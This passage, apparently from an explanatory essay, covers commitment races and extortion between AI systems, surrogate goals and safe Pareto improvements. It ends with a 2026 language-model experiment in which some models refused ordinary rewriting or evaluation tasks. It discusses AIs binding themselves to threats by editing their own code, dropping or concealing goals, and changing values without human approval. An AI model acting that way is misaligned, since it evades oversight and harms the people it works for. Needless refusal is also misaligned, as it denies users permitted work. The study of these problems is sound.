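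The race arises because, as explained earlier, agents that choose only by expected consequences make threats they expect to work and give in to threats when resisting would be worse for them. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore control the other.

Dealing with each other repeatedly would not necessarily help. According to the folk theorem in game theory, a wide range of outcomes, including very lopsided ones, can be stable when players keep meeting.

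People rarely get into serious races of this kind, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents could ignore the threat because she was physically unable to carry it out. An AI might be able to bind itself to such a threat by altering its own code.

### What it means to commit first

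Whether an agent commits "first" depends on which of the other agent's commitments it knew about when it made its own, not on which commitment came earlier in time. Each agent learns about the other in its own order.

Suppose a distant agent committed to its threat a billion years before anyone built the AI, but only after working out what the AI would do. If the AI commits to refusing before it has thought about this agent, its choice influenced the threat but not the other way round, so the AI has effectively moved first. But if the agent committed to its threat without modelling the AI, neither choice influenced the other, and the AI refuses and the agent carries out the threat.

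Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, which is attractive to an agent racing to commit first. But a real agent can't instantly work out which commitments it would want, because that depends on game theory and on what other agents' programs will do. It has to decide how long to think before it commits.

Kokotajlo compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to leave a growing pot alone or end the game by taking the larger share. Together, the players do best by letting the pot grow, but each has a reason to end the game early. Similarly, agents in a commitment race would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

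One objection is that an AI fooled by this argument would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it.

### Incompatible demands

In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AI systems want the same resource. Each can build a successor bound to demand 60% of it, but the other AI needs time to verify that it has done so. During that delay, both AIs may lock in the demand, and the two demands add up to 120% of the resource.

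Two AIs can end up in a fight by both locking in demands, even if neither is reckless. Suppose each can lock in a demand for 60% of the resource. If only one does, the other accepts the remaining 40%. If neither does, they split the resource equally, and if both do, they fight and get nothing. An AI that thinks the other has locked in its demand with probability *p* expects 60 × (1 − *p*) percent of the resource from locking in and 40 × *p* + 50 × (1 − *p*) percent from waiting, so locking in is better when *p* is below one fifth. If each AI puts *p* at one in ten, each expects 54% from locking in and 49% from waiting, so both lock in and get nothing.

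DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that very intelligent agents could fight even though both would prefer almost any settlement. People often find this implausible, but a choice can turn out badly and still have been the best bet given what the agent knew. An AI and a distant agent are in a worse position than two AIs that can inspect each other's commitments, because they never can.

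Kokotajlo describes two AIs that are trying to protect themselves. After thinking for a while about game theory, each rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

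The *Nash solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without an agreement. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide. The first can use all of them, but the second can use only 50.

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could gain | 100 | 50 |
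| Nash solution | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If the first AI adopts Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second adopts Nash, they claim 116.7 units between them, and each considers the other a bully. If they swap standards, they claim only 83.3 units and have no conflict. The war requires each AI to have chosen the standard that favours it, which could easily happen if each chose with its own interests in mind.

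The same could happen with threats. An AI that has committed to refuse extortion might meet a distant agent that has committed to punish anyone who won't pay a fair price, and they might disagree about the baseline that determines whether the demand is extortion or a fair price.

### Learning and bargaining strength

Some people expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid these problems by being updateless. Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness, argues that they probably won't, because an agent can gain bargaining strength this way only by giving up some of the benefits of learning.

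He illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that doesn't know the answer wants to be the kind that pays. If it learns the digit and lets its choice depend on it, it will refuse whenever the digit is the one that requires payment, and a predictor who foresees this will never reward it. But knowing more mathematics is useful in many other situations.

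Chicken involves the same trade-off. A cautious driver might watch the other and go straight only if the other swerves. This avoids a crash, but anyone who knows about the strategy will go straight and win, because the cautious driver's choice depends on theirs. Merely thinking about what an opponent will probably do can create the same dependence, because it amounts to a rough simulation of the opponent. An agent that notices this danger may commit at once, before it thinks any further. If two agents do this, each expecting the other to back down, they crash.

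Other agents could still exploit an agent that learned everything and decided afterwards which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. If the decision did not depend on the information, the agent would be updateless.

An agent's prior, the beliefs it starts with, determines how much it should let its actions depend on what it learns. An agent that expects most opponents to be timid will prefer to commit early, while one that expects stubborn opponents will want to stay flexible. Soto concludes that no rule is right for every prior. A newly built AI would find a few commitments clearly good and a few clearly bad, and would have to make a vague guess about the rest without thinking too much.

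Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness does not involve refusing to learn. An updateless agent responds to information as its past self would have wanted, so learning something never causes it to act against its earlier plans. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if some perverse agent punished it specifically for knowing something, even though doing so left the punisher worse off.

Soto agreed, and said that describing updateless agents as "scared" of information had been a simplification. Such an agent can learn anything, but it has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on what it learns, and that decision can be wrong. Two agents with different priors can each follow the policy that looks best to them and still end up in a fight, as can two agents with different ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky's reply therefore removes the worry about learning, but it doesn't show that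 the agents' commitments will be compatible.

Greater intelligence may not solve this. Soto points out that getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself. Smarter agents would find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will easily coordinate without commitment races.

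An agent could compromise by setting aside its observations but always acting on the results of its own reasoning. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose the bet about pi, but that may not matter much if such bets are rare. Soto objects that other agents may not accept the same limit. The compromise could also leave an AI open to acausal extortion, because it discovers such threats by reasoning.

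### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose in *Open-minded updatelessness* that when the agent becomes aware of this possibility, it should ask what prior it ought to have had at the outset, then follow the policy that would have looked best under that prior. A closed-minded updateless agent would stick to its original plan.

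In this version of Chicken, a predictor moves first and the agent responds. The agent loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if it alone swerves, and loses nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor goes straight only if it foresees that the agent will then swerve. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. If *p* is the probability that the predictor is crazy, an agent that always goes straight loses 10 × *p* on average, and an agent that swerves whenever the predictor goes straight loses 1. Swerving is better when *p* is above one tenth.

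Suppose the agent has never thought of crazy predictors and plans to always go straight. The predictor unexpectedly goes straight too. The agent realises that the predictor might be crazy and decides that it should have given this a probability of one half from the start. With that probability, its original plan would lose 5 on average, so it swerves and loses 1.

But a normal predictor can foresee this change of mind and go straight on purpose, so that the agent will think of crazy predictors and swerve. A closed-minded agent would have lost nothing against the same predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

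For an AI facing extortion, the crazy predictor corresponds to a threatener that nothing can deter. An AI that committed to refuse, and only later realised such threateners might exist, could start giving in. This would encourage other threateners to make it think of them.

The proposal assumes that the agent can work out what its prior should have been, but Macé and colleagues do not say how. They also set aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics. This is a serious gap for distant agents, because an AI can learn about a particular distant threatener only by reasoning.

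Open-minded updatelessness would help the two AIs that punish bullying if they fought only because neither had considered the other's idea of fairness. It would not help the two that each demanded 60%, because each knew the other might make the same demand and chose not to wait and see. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents that avoid reacting to each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, and they may have different priors about who will swerve.

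### Accepting an unfair split some of the time

Yudkowsky argues that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a commitment. He uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer has committed to keeping $6. The responder accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to propose an equal split.

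In general, if the fair share is *F* and the proposer keeps *D*, the responder accepts with a probability just under *F*/*D*.

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | just under $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 |

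The proposer gains nothing by committing earlier, because the responder's rule doesn't depend on who committed first. The responder also keeps some of the benefit of the deal, whereas rejecting every unfair split would leave it with nothing each time. If the proposer believes $6 is fair, the two sides still reach agreement about five times in six.

Yudkowsky set out the principle behind this in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent may accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair deal. Suppose a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each side 8. The agent can accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other side 11, but not one that gives it 11 and the other side 13, because the second deal would reward the other side for claiming more. *Cooperative Oracles*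 (2017) develops this formally by giving each player a set of outcomes it considers fair.

The rule must also account for what the other side loses if there is no deal. Applied to a threat, the rule becomes the policy of occasional compliance discussed earlier.

The proposal assumes that the responder already knows what is fair. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, calling the fair solution "magical" because he is asking how to use it, not how to find it. The proposal also assumes that the proposer adjusts its demands to the responder's policy. DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident about that. The responder refuses to adjust its policy to the proposer's demands, to avoid being exploited, and the proposer may reason the same way. It could demand $8 from everyone, expecting most to give in. That would be a bad bet against this responder, but the responder would still get only $1.25 on average.

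In a related proposal, both sides make a series of fallback offers, each slightly worse for both, until they find one they can agree on. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI, Friendly, bargaining with a misaligned AI, Clippy. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if there is a risk of a serious fight. If Clippy agrees to the fallback procedure, that risk disappears and Friendly may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined.

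Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubts that it has the kind of solution Yudkowsky has in mind. He does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about the ultimatum game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he does not know how to resolve the underlying problem. Kokotajlo largely agrees that truly rational agents would handle these cases well, but he worries that real AI systems may not be rational in that sense, either because their developers build them on a standard theory such as causal decision theory or because they commit themselves early, before they know better.

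### Whether superintelligences could easily solve the problem

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that agents face no real time pressure to commit. An agent has to commit before it simulates the other side closely enough to see the other side's commitment, and before it has used so much computing power on the decision that others can no longer simulate it. Within those limits it can think for as long as it likes, so it has no reason to commit hastily.

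The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if two commitments turn out to be incompatible. If two sides each commit to demanding 51% of a pie without looking at the other's commitment, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. As each side loses more, it punishes the other more, until both end up with 47%.

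The second penalty discourages greed. Without it, someone could demand 70% in the hope of meeting an opponent who asks for only 30%. They would lose nothing by trying, since any demand above 49% would be cut back to 49%.

The method works well only if the demands are nearly compatible. If both sides demand *D*%, each keeps (200 − 3*D*)%. The two AIs that demanded 60% would keep 20% each, and demands of two thirds or more would leave nothing. The post predicts that superintelligences will guess each other's commitments accurately enough to avoid large overlaps, but this assumes much of what is in dispute. Each side must also be able to destroy part of what the other has. An AI could do this to a distant agent only by causing harm in its own region that the distant agent cares about.

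The author became less confident within days, first worrying that an AI might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but then found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, agreeing to yield to anyone who had locked in a demand before realising it would do so. The exception avoids some fights, and it seems not to encourage more demands, because it covers only those who didn't know about it. But if agents generally make this exception, those who lock in a large demand without thinking do best, so agents again have a reason to rush to commit. The author now claims only that the punishment rule might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

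A commenter suggested refusing agents that have made themselves immovable. Such an agent can no longer change, but refusing it punishes its earlier decision to become immovable. If many unfair bargainers made themselves immovable, others would learn to suspect every immovable agent and refuse them all. The post's author thought this might be a better argument than the original one, but was unsure. The argument works only if the unfair bargainer at least roughly foresaw the refusal when it decided to make itself immovable.

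Another proposal would make all commitments provisional for a fixed period, after which each party could confirm or withdraw its own based on what the others had done. This might help AI systems that can observe one another, though it could start new races over the final decision. It could not help an AI and a distant agent, because neither would see the other's provisional commitment.

Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI could instead keep studying bargaining in general but put off thinking in detail about what particular adversaries might commit to. It would then have time to find a good policy before it learned anything that weakened its position. But the AI would have to recognise dangerous lines of thought before following them very far, and a distant agent might already have locked in its threat before the AI finished.

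## Surrogate goals, which redirect threats to something harmless

A commitment to refuse can fail if the distant agent misjudges the AI or has locked in its threat first. In either case, the principals lose 50 units. A *surrogate goal* is meant to make that outcome harmless. It is an extra goal that developers give an AI so that threateners will target something its principals don't care about.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent, Alice, who wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the threatener goes ahead, he makes a harmless sphere and she stays alive.

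A *default threat* targets what the principals value, while a *surrogate threat* takes the same resources to carry out but targets something harmless. Suppose the AI in the running example gives in to either kind of threat 40% of the time.

| | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Principals' expected loss from conceding | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Principals' expected loss from harm | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0 |
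| Principals' total expected loss | 34 | 4 |
| Distant agent's expected gain | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 |

A surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion, since the principals still lose 4 units they would have kept without the threat. But the distant agent does as well as before, so it has no reason to resist the change, whereas a commitment to refuse takes away its gain. Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

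### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann coined the term in his 2017 post. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in his Arbital entry *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, where he argues that an exact representation of human values would let an extortionist work out what to threaten.

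Besides extortion, Yudkowsky was concerned about accidents. An AI that maximises human values is very similar in design to one that minimises them, and in a badly built system a single error could reverse a sign and turn one into the other. He thinks developers have to accept this kind of closeness to ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Far fewer designs lead to outcomes worse than extinction, so he would keep AI systems well away from those designs.

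One apparent solution is to add a decoy to the AI's goals, so that it regards a meaningless event, such as somebody writing a particular long number on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. Extortionists would then threaten to write the number instead of threatening real harm. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that number, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

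Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would have a reason to write the number if its successor didn't mind, so it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built. He considers instead using an event that would happen at least once anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep the goal, since a successor without it would let the event happen. But developers would have to weight the goal carefully, or the AI might neglect everything else to prevent the event.

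Baumann agrees that an agent might want to delete its surrogate goal, or protect that goal with a second surrogate. He suggests making the agent care about keeping its new goals, though he admits it is unclear how to do this without also blocking useful changes. An updateless agent avoids the problem because it doesn't need to change its goals. If the best policy by its original values is to take threats to make the sphere seriously, it follows that policy.

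### Conditions for deflecting a threat

A surrogate goal works as intended only if three things are true:

- The threatener believes that the AI cares about the surrogate.
- The harmless act costs the threatener as much as the harmful one.
- The AI gives in to surrogate threats as often as it would have given in to default threats.

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the AI really has it. Threateners have reason to be suspicious, because an agent would do even better by pretending to have a surrogate goal and ignoring threats against it. If a threatener doubts the goal, it makes the default threat and the AI responds as it always would have, so the surrogate goal neither helps nor harms.

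Genuine surrogate goals can also look fake, because people often judge what an agent values by its behaviour, and a good surrogate goal doesn't affect ordinary behaviour. If it did, the agent would waste resources on it. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that an agent could prove it cares about the surrogate goal by devoting resources to it, but this would leave less for its original goals. He would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone could inspect. Developers can also help by including the surrogate goal from the start, since an agent that adds one later has a reason to keep it secret, because revealing it invites threats.

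A platinum sphere could become cheaper to make if mining improved, or more expensive if other industries used up the platinum. Threateners will go back to the default threat if the sphere costs more than the original harm, and threats become more attractive if it costs less. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate whose cost changes along with that of the original harm, or even a rule that picks a different surrogate for each set of circumstances.

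*Concessions.* Suppose the AI gives in to default threats 40% of the time but to surrogate threats only 20% of the time. The distant agent expects to gain 1 unit from a default threat and to lose 2 units from a surrogate threat, so it makes the default threat. If the AI instead gives in to surrogate threats 60% of the time, the distant agent's expected gain rises from 1 unit to 4 and the principals' expected loss rises from 4 units to 6.

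The surrogate must also be separate from what the principals value. "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate for Alice because a death threat would target both the surrogate and her original goal of staying alive. Even with a separate surrogate, a threatener could add pressure by threatening both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests that she should mind larger spheres more, so that the threatener could add pressure by threatening to make a larger sphere instead.

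An AI with a strong fear of spheres might devote all its resources to preventing them. A surrogate that almost never occurs by accident reduces this danger. The AI could also care about spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat, but it would then need to tell threats from trades, which is as hard as it is for an AI that refuses all threats.

### How strongly the AI should care about the surrogate

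If the AI cares equally about both harms, the distant agent gains equally from either threat and might still choose the default one. Developers could break the tie by making the AI less willing to give in to default threats. But if the agent overlooked the surrogate goal, the AI would refuse its threats more often than before, and the agent would carry out more of them. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this drawback and use equal weights in their experiment.

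DiGiovanni prefers to have the AI care slightly more about the surrogate. The AI would then be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to a default threat that is slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. If the distant agent fully believes that the AI has the surrogate goal, a tiny difference is enough to make it choose the surrogate threat.

With a larger difference, the distant agent can prefer the surrogate threat even if it has some doubt that the surrogate goal is genuine. Suppose it would lose 4 units by carrying out the surrogate threat and 5 by carrying out the default threat, and the AI responds to the surrogate threat as it would to the default one. If the agent were certain of this response, it would expect to gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 units from the surrogate threat, compared with 1 unit from the default threat. If it instead gives probability *b* to the surrogate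 goal being genuine, and expects the AI to ignore the surrogate threat otherwise, its expected gain from that threat is 5.6*b* − 4, which is above 1 if *b* is above 89%. If it would lose 5 units by carrying out either threat, any doubt would make it prefer the default threat.

The drawback is that threats that are easier to carry out are worth making against AIs that are less likely to give in. If the distant agent would lose 5 units by carrying out a threat, it needs more than a one in three chance of compliance to make the threat worthwhile. If it would lose only 4 units, it needs about 29%. An AI that gave in 30% of the time would have faced no threat before, but it would now face one and lose an average of 3 units.

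### When the threatener knows its own costs better

Developers can't make the surrogate threat exactly as easy to carry out as the original if only the threatener knows how hard each one is. The AI might think the sphere is the easier option even though the threatener has some private reason to prefer the original harm. Developers can make the surrogate threat easier to carry out as a safety margin, but they then give up some bargaining power.

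*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) compares these effects in a model where the two sides bargain over the payment and are assumed to reach the Nash bargaining solution. If the threatener is certain to carry out the threat after a refusal, the payment is half the difference between the harm to the target and the threatener's own loss from carrying it out. Each unit by which the surrogate goal reduces the threatener's loss therefore raises the payment by half a unit.

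In his example, the cost of each kind of threat is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table applies his formulas to the 30 units of expected harm in the running example.

| Average saving to the threatener from using the surrogate | Chance that it chooses the surrogate | Expected harm avoided | Average increase in the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 15.0 units | 0.3 units |
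| 1 unit | 76% | 22.8 units | 0.6 units |
| 2 units | 92% | 27.6 units | 1.0 units |
| 3 units | 98% | 29.5 units | 1.5 units |

No row shows a surrogate that deflects nearly every threat without also raising the payment. The surrogate is still clearly worthwhile with these figures, because the harm is large compared with the uncertainty about costs. If the harm were small or the threatener rarely carried out its threats, there might be no surrogate worth adopting.

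The threatener may also be uncertain, as it probably knows less about how the AI responds to threats involving spheres than to ordinary threats. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, shows that this doesn't matter if the threatener cares only about the average result. But some threateners might strongly dislike the risk of choosing a target that turns out to be almost invulnerable. In one version of his model, the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, but its estimate for the surrogate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The threatener then chooses the surrogate only if its median vulnerability is at least about 65% higher than the original goal's. Baumann says it is unclear whether real threateners have such preferences.

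### The temptation to refuse more often

Once threats are harmless, the principals would do best if the AI refused every time. They would then lose nothing, while the distant agent would lose 5 units whenever it carried out a surrogate threat. If the distant agent foresaw this, it would go back to default threats.

A story about bandits who ambush a caravan shows how hard this temptation is to remove. The bandits normally carry weapons, but they could come unarmed if the caravan agreed to respond as though they were armed. Each cell of the table shows the caravan's result first.

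| | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Both sides would be better off if the bandits came unarmed and the caravan still gave in. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits gets 9 by telling the caravan to resist and only 4 by telling it to give in. The bandits can work this out, so they bring weapons. Even if no merchant plans to cheat, resistance will spread when many merchants send out caravans and copy the most profitable ones.

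Defenders of surrogate goals reply that the caravan needs to make a stronger promise. It must work out how often it would resist if all bandits were armed, and then resist that often. This would solve the problem, but it is hard to know what anyone would have done in a world without unarmed robbery, and harder still to prove it to the bandits.

An easier method is to give the decision to somebody who has something to lose. Suppose two companies in a dispute each hire a lawyer and pay them as if the surrogate harm were real. The lawyers might know that nobody else minds the harm, but they would bargain as usual because their fees would depend on whether it happened. A company might still be tempted to hire a more aggressive lawyer than before. An AI with a genuine surrogate goal is in the lawyer's position. An agent without the goal would risk nothing by setting the demands too high, so DiGiovanni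 thinks developers may need to add the goal before the AI makes any other commitments about bargaining.

The principals could spoil this arrangement by keeping the power to overrule the AI. They would have every reason to stop it from giving up 10 units to prevent a platinum sphere. A distant agent that expected them to intervene would threaten something they cared about instead. Developers face a similar conflict if they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but DiGiovanni points out that if a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult anyone.

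Surrogate goals might also attract threateners who would not have made default threats. A threatener that is unwilling to kill might be willing to make a sphere. Suppose a fraction *s* of distant agents would make the default threat, but all of them would make the surrogate threat. The principals' average loss per distant agent is 34 × *s* without the surrogate and 4 with it, so the surrogate helps only if *s* is above about 12%. The first group finds the two threats equally undesirable to carry out, but the others find the default threat worse because they object to causing suffering. No single surrogate can match the original harm in this respect for every threatener.

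### Surrogate goals without contact

Alice can tell people that she hates platinum spheres, and they can watch or inspect her if they doubt it. A distant agent never sees the AI's behaviour, so it has to discover the surrogate goal by modelling the AI. This removes the conflict between looking sincere and behaving normally. Baumann expects that advanced agents may be able to simulate each other faithfully, and a faithful simulation of the AI would include its surrogate goal.

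A distant agent with a rougher model of the AI might learn its ordinary values but not the surrogate. The agent could guess that many minds dislike suffering, perhaps by thinking about how minds evolve, but it couldn't guess in this way that one of them dislikes spheres 42.82 cm across. If it identifies the surrogate with probability *i* and otherwise makes the default threat, the principals' expected loss is 34 − 30 × *i*. When *i* is 0.5, their expected loss is 19 units instead of 34.

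The AI could make the surrogate easier to guess by choosing one that another agent would think of independently. Wasting resources is a natural candidate. If the distant agent would have used 5 units of resources to cause suffering, it could threaten to destroy 5 units of its own resources instead. Both threats would then use the same amount, even though the AI doesn't know how many resources it takes to cause suffering in that region. The AI could also adopt what Baumann calls an indirect surrogate goal, which means caring about whatever surrogate it would choose if it could work out all the details. A threatener would have to do the same reasoning to find out what to threaten, and if it failed, it might threaten the original goal instead.

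The AI's choice also depends on what other AI systems do. Baumann gives the example of a person whose relatives also want her to stay alive. If each family member chooses a different surrogate, a threat to kill her is still the only one that works on the whole family at once. Similarly, a distant agent could use one act of cruelty to threaten every AI that cares about suffering. With three such AI systems, the agent would use 5 units in total on the default threat, but 15 on three separate surrogate threats. A shared surrogate would solve this, but AI systems that can't communicate would have to choose the same one independently. Some might also prefer an unusual surrogate so that fewer threats are aimed at them.

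A distant agent may not use the surrogate even if it finds it. A spiteful agent wants the suffering itself, so it has no use for a harmless substitute. An agent that committed to a default threat before considering surrogates might be unable to switch. A surrogate goal is most useful against agents that threaten only for gain but misjudge the AI, or that lock in a threat at the same time as the AI locks in a refusal. In the second case, the principals lose nothing if the threat is against the surrogate.

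The usefulness of a surrogate goal still depends on how the AI makes decisions. A CDT agent that is sure of its own situation already ignores threats from distant agents, and developers who follow CDT would see no point in adding a surrogate goal to deflect those threats. An updateless AI could adopt a surrogate goal as part of its policy if it expected enough distant agents to discover the goal.

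### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published the experiment mentioned earlier, and they knew of no previous experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money the same way they would respond to an ordinary threat of the same cost.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write the 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers asked the model whether the target should give in and collected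 20 answers for each scenario.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement, since they would already treat real and surrogate threats alike. Other models, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect the training data caused this. People rarely threaten to do something harmless, so when someone in a text threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the target probably has some reason to fear it. The researchers added instructions and examples to correct both tendencies, so the results don't show how the models would respond to threats without such guidance.

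They compared four methods:

- *Prompting.* The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- *Three steps.* The model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding default threat. It then responds to the rewritten version.
- *Three steps with a trained translator.* This is the same procedure, but the researchers fine-tune the model that does the rewriting.
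- *Fine-tuning.* The researchers train a model directly on examples of the desired responses.

The three steps run in separate conversations, so the model that makes the final decision never receives the surrogate threat. If it did, it might give in less often because the threat is harmless. If detection and rewriting were perfect, the model would respond the same way to both kinds of threat.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one variant, they trained the model to respond to each surrogate threat with the answer it had given to the matching default threat. This worked better than training it on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. They also trained it to keep its usual responses to default threats and to refuse pointless threats.

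The main measure was the difference between how often a model gave in to surrogate threats after the change and how often it had given in to default threats before. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A model that began to protect banknotes from accidental fires would be pursuing the surrogate goal where it should not.

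| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5% |
| Prompting, with an answer only | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10% |
| Three steps | A close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |

Using a trained translator in the three-step procedure also worked better than prompting. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure left responses to default threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. Prompting had more erratic side effects. With prompting, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the ability tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because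 it had the fewest side effects. The evidence has a gap, because GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting and so produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, were already old when the results came out, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. The experiment shows that fairly simple methods could produce the third condition, equal concessions, in models of that period. It did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The model had only two responses to choose from, and every surrogate threat had an obvious default counterpart. A real target might fight back, for example by running advertisements to counter the rumours, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much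 other agents extract with each kind of threat.

All the threats were ordinary ones that arrived as text. This matters most for the three-step procedure, which checks and rewrites what the model reads. In acausal extortion, the threat would first appear in the AI's own reasoning, after the check, so developers would have to apply the procedure to the AI's thoughts as well.

Later work at the Center on Long-Term Risk looks at whether models can reason about such arrangements themselves. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, proposes tests for commitments and reasoning mistakes that could rule out safe Pareto improvements such as surrogate goals. His research agenda reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas even when given a lot of background material. An AI that had to devise its own surrogate goal,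 and guess which one a distant agent would expect, would need to reason considerably better.

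## Safe Pareto improvements, which make failed bargaining less costly

A surrogate goal belongs to a larger family of arrangements that leave the parties' demands unchanged but reduce the harm if they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a formal definition. In its model, each principal sends a representative to play a game for them. By default, the principals tell their representatives to play as well as they can. The principals trust the representatives' judgement more than their own, but they can't predict the result or even assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

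The principals may jointly change the instructions, by ruling out some actions or by telling the representatives to value outcomes differently. Let *G* be the original game, *G*′ the game under the new instructions, and Π the outcome that the representatives reach in each. The new instructions are a *safe Pareto improvement* if, for every principal *i*,

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) with certainty.

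Here *u*ᵢ is the value of an outcome to principal *i*, which may differ from the value the representative is instructed to use. A safe Pareto improvement must leave every principal at least as well off as in the original game, however the representatives would have played it, and not just on average.

### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Aliceland's result comes first in each cell.

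| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

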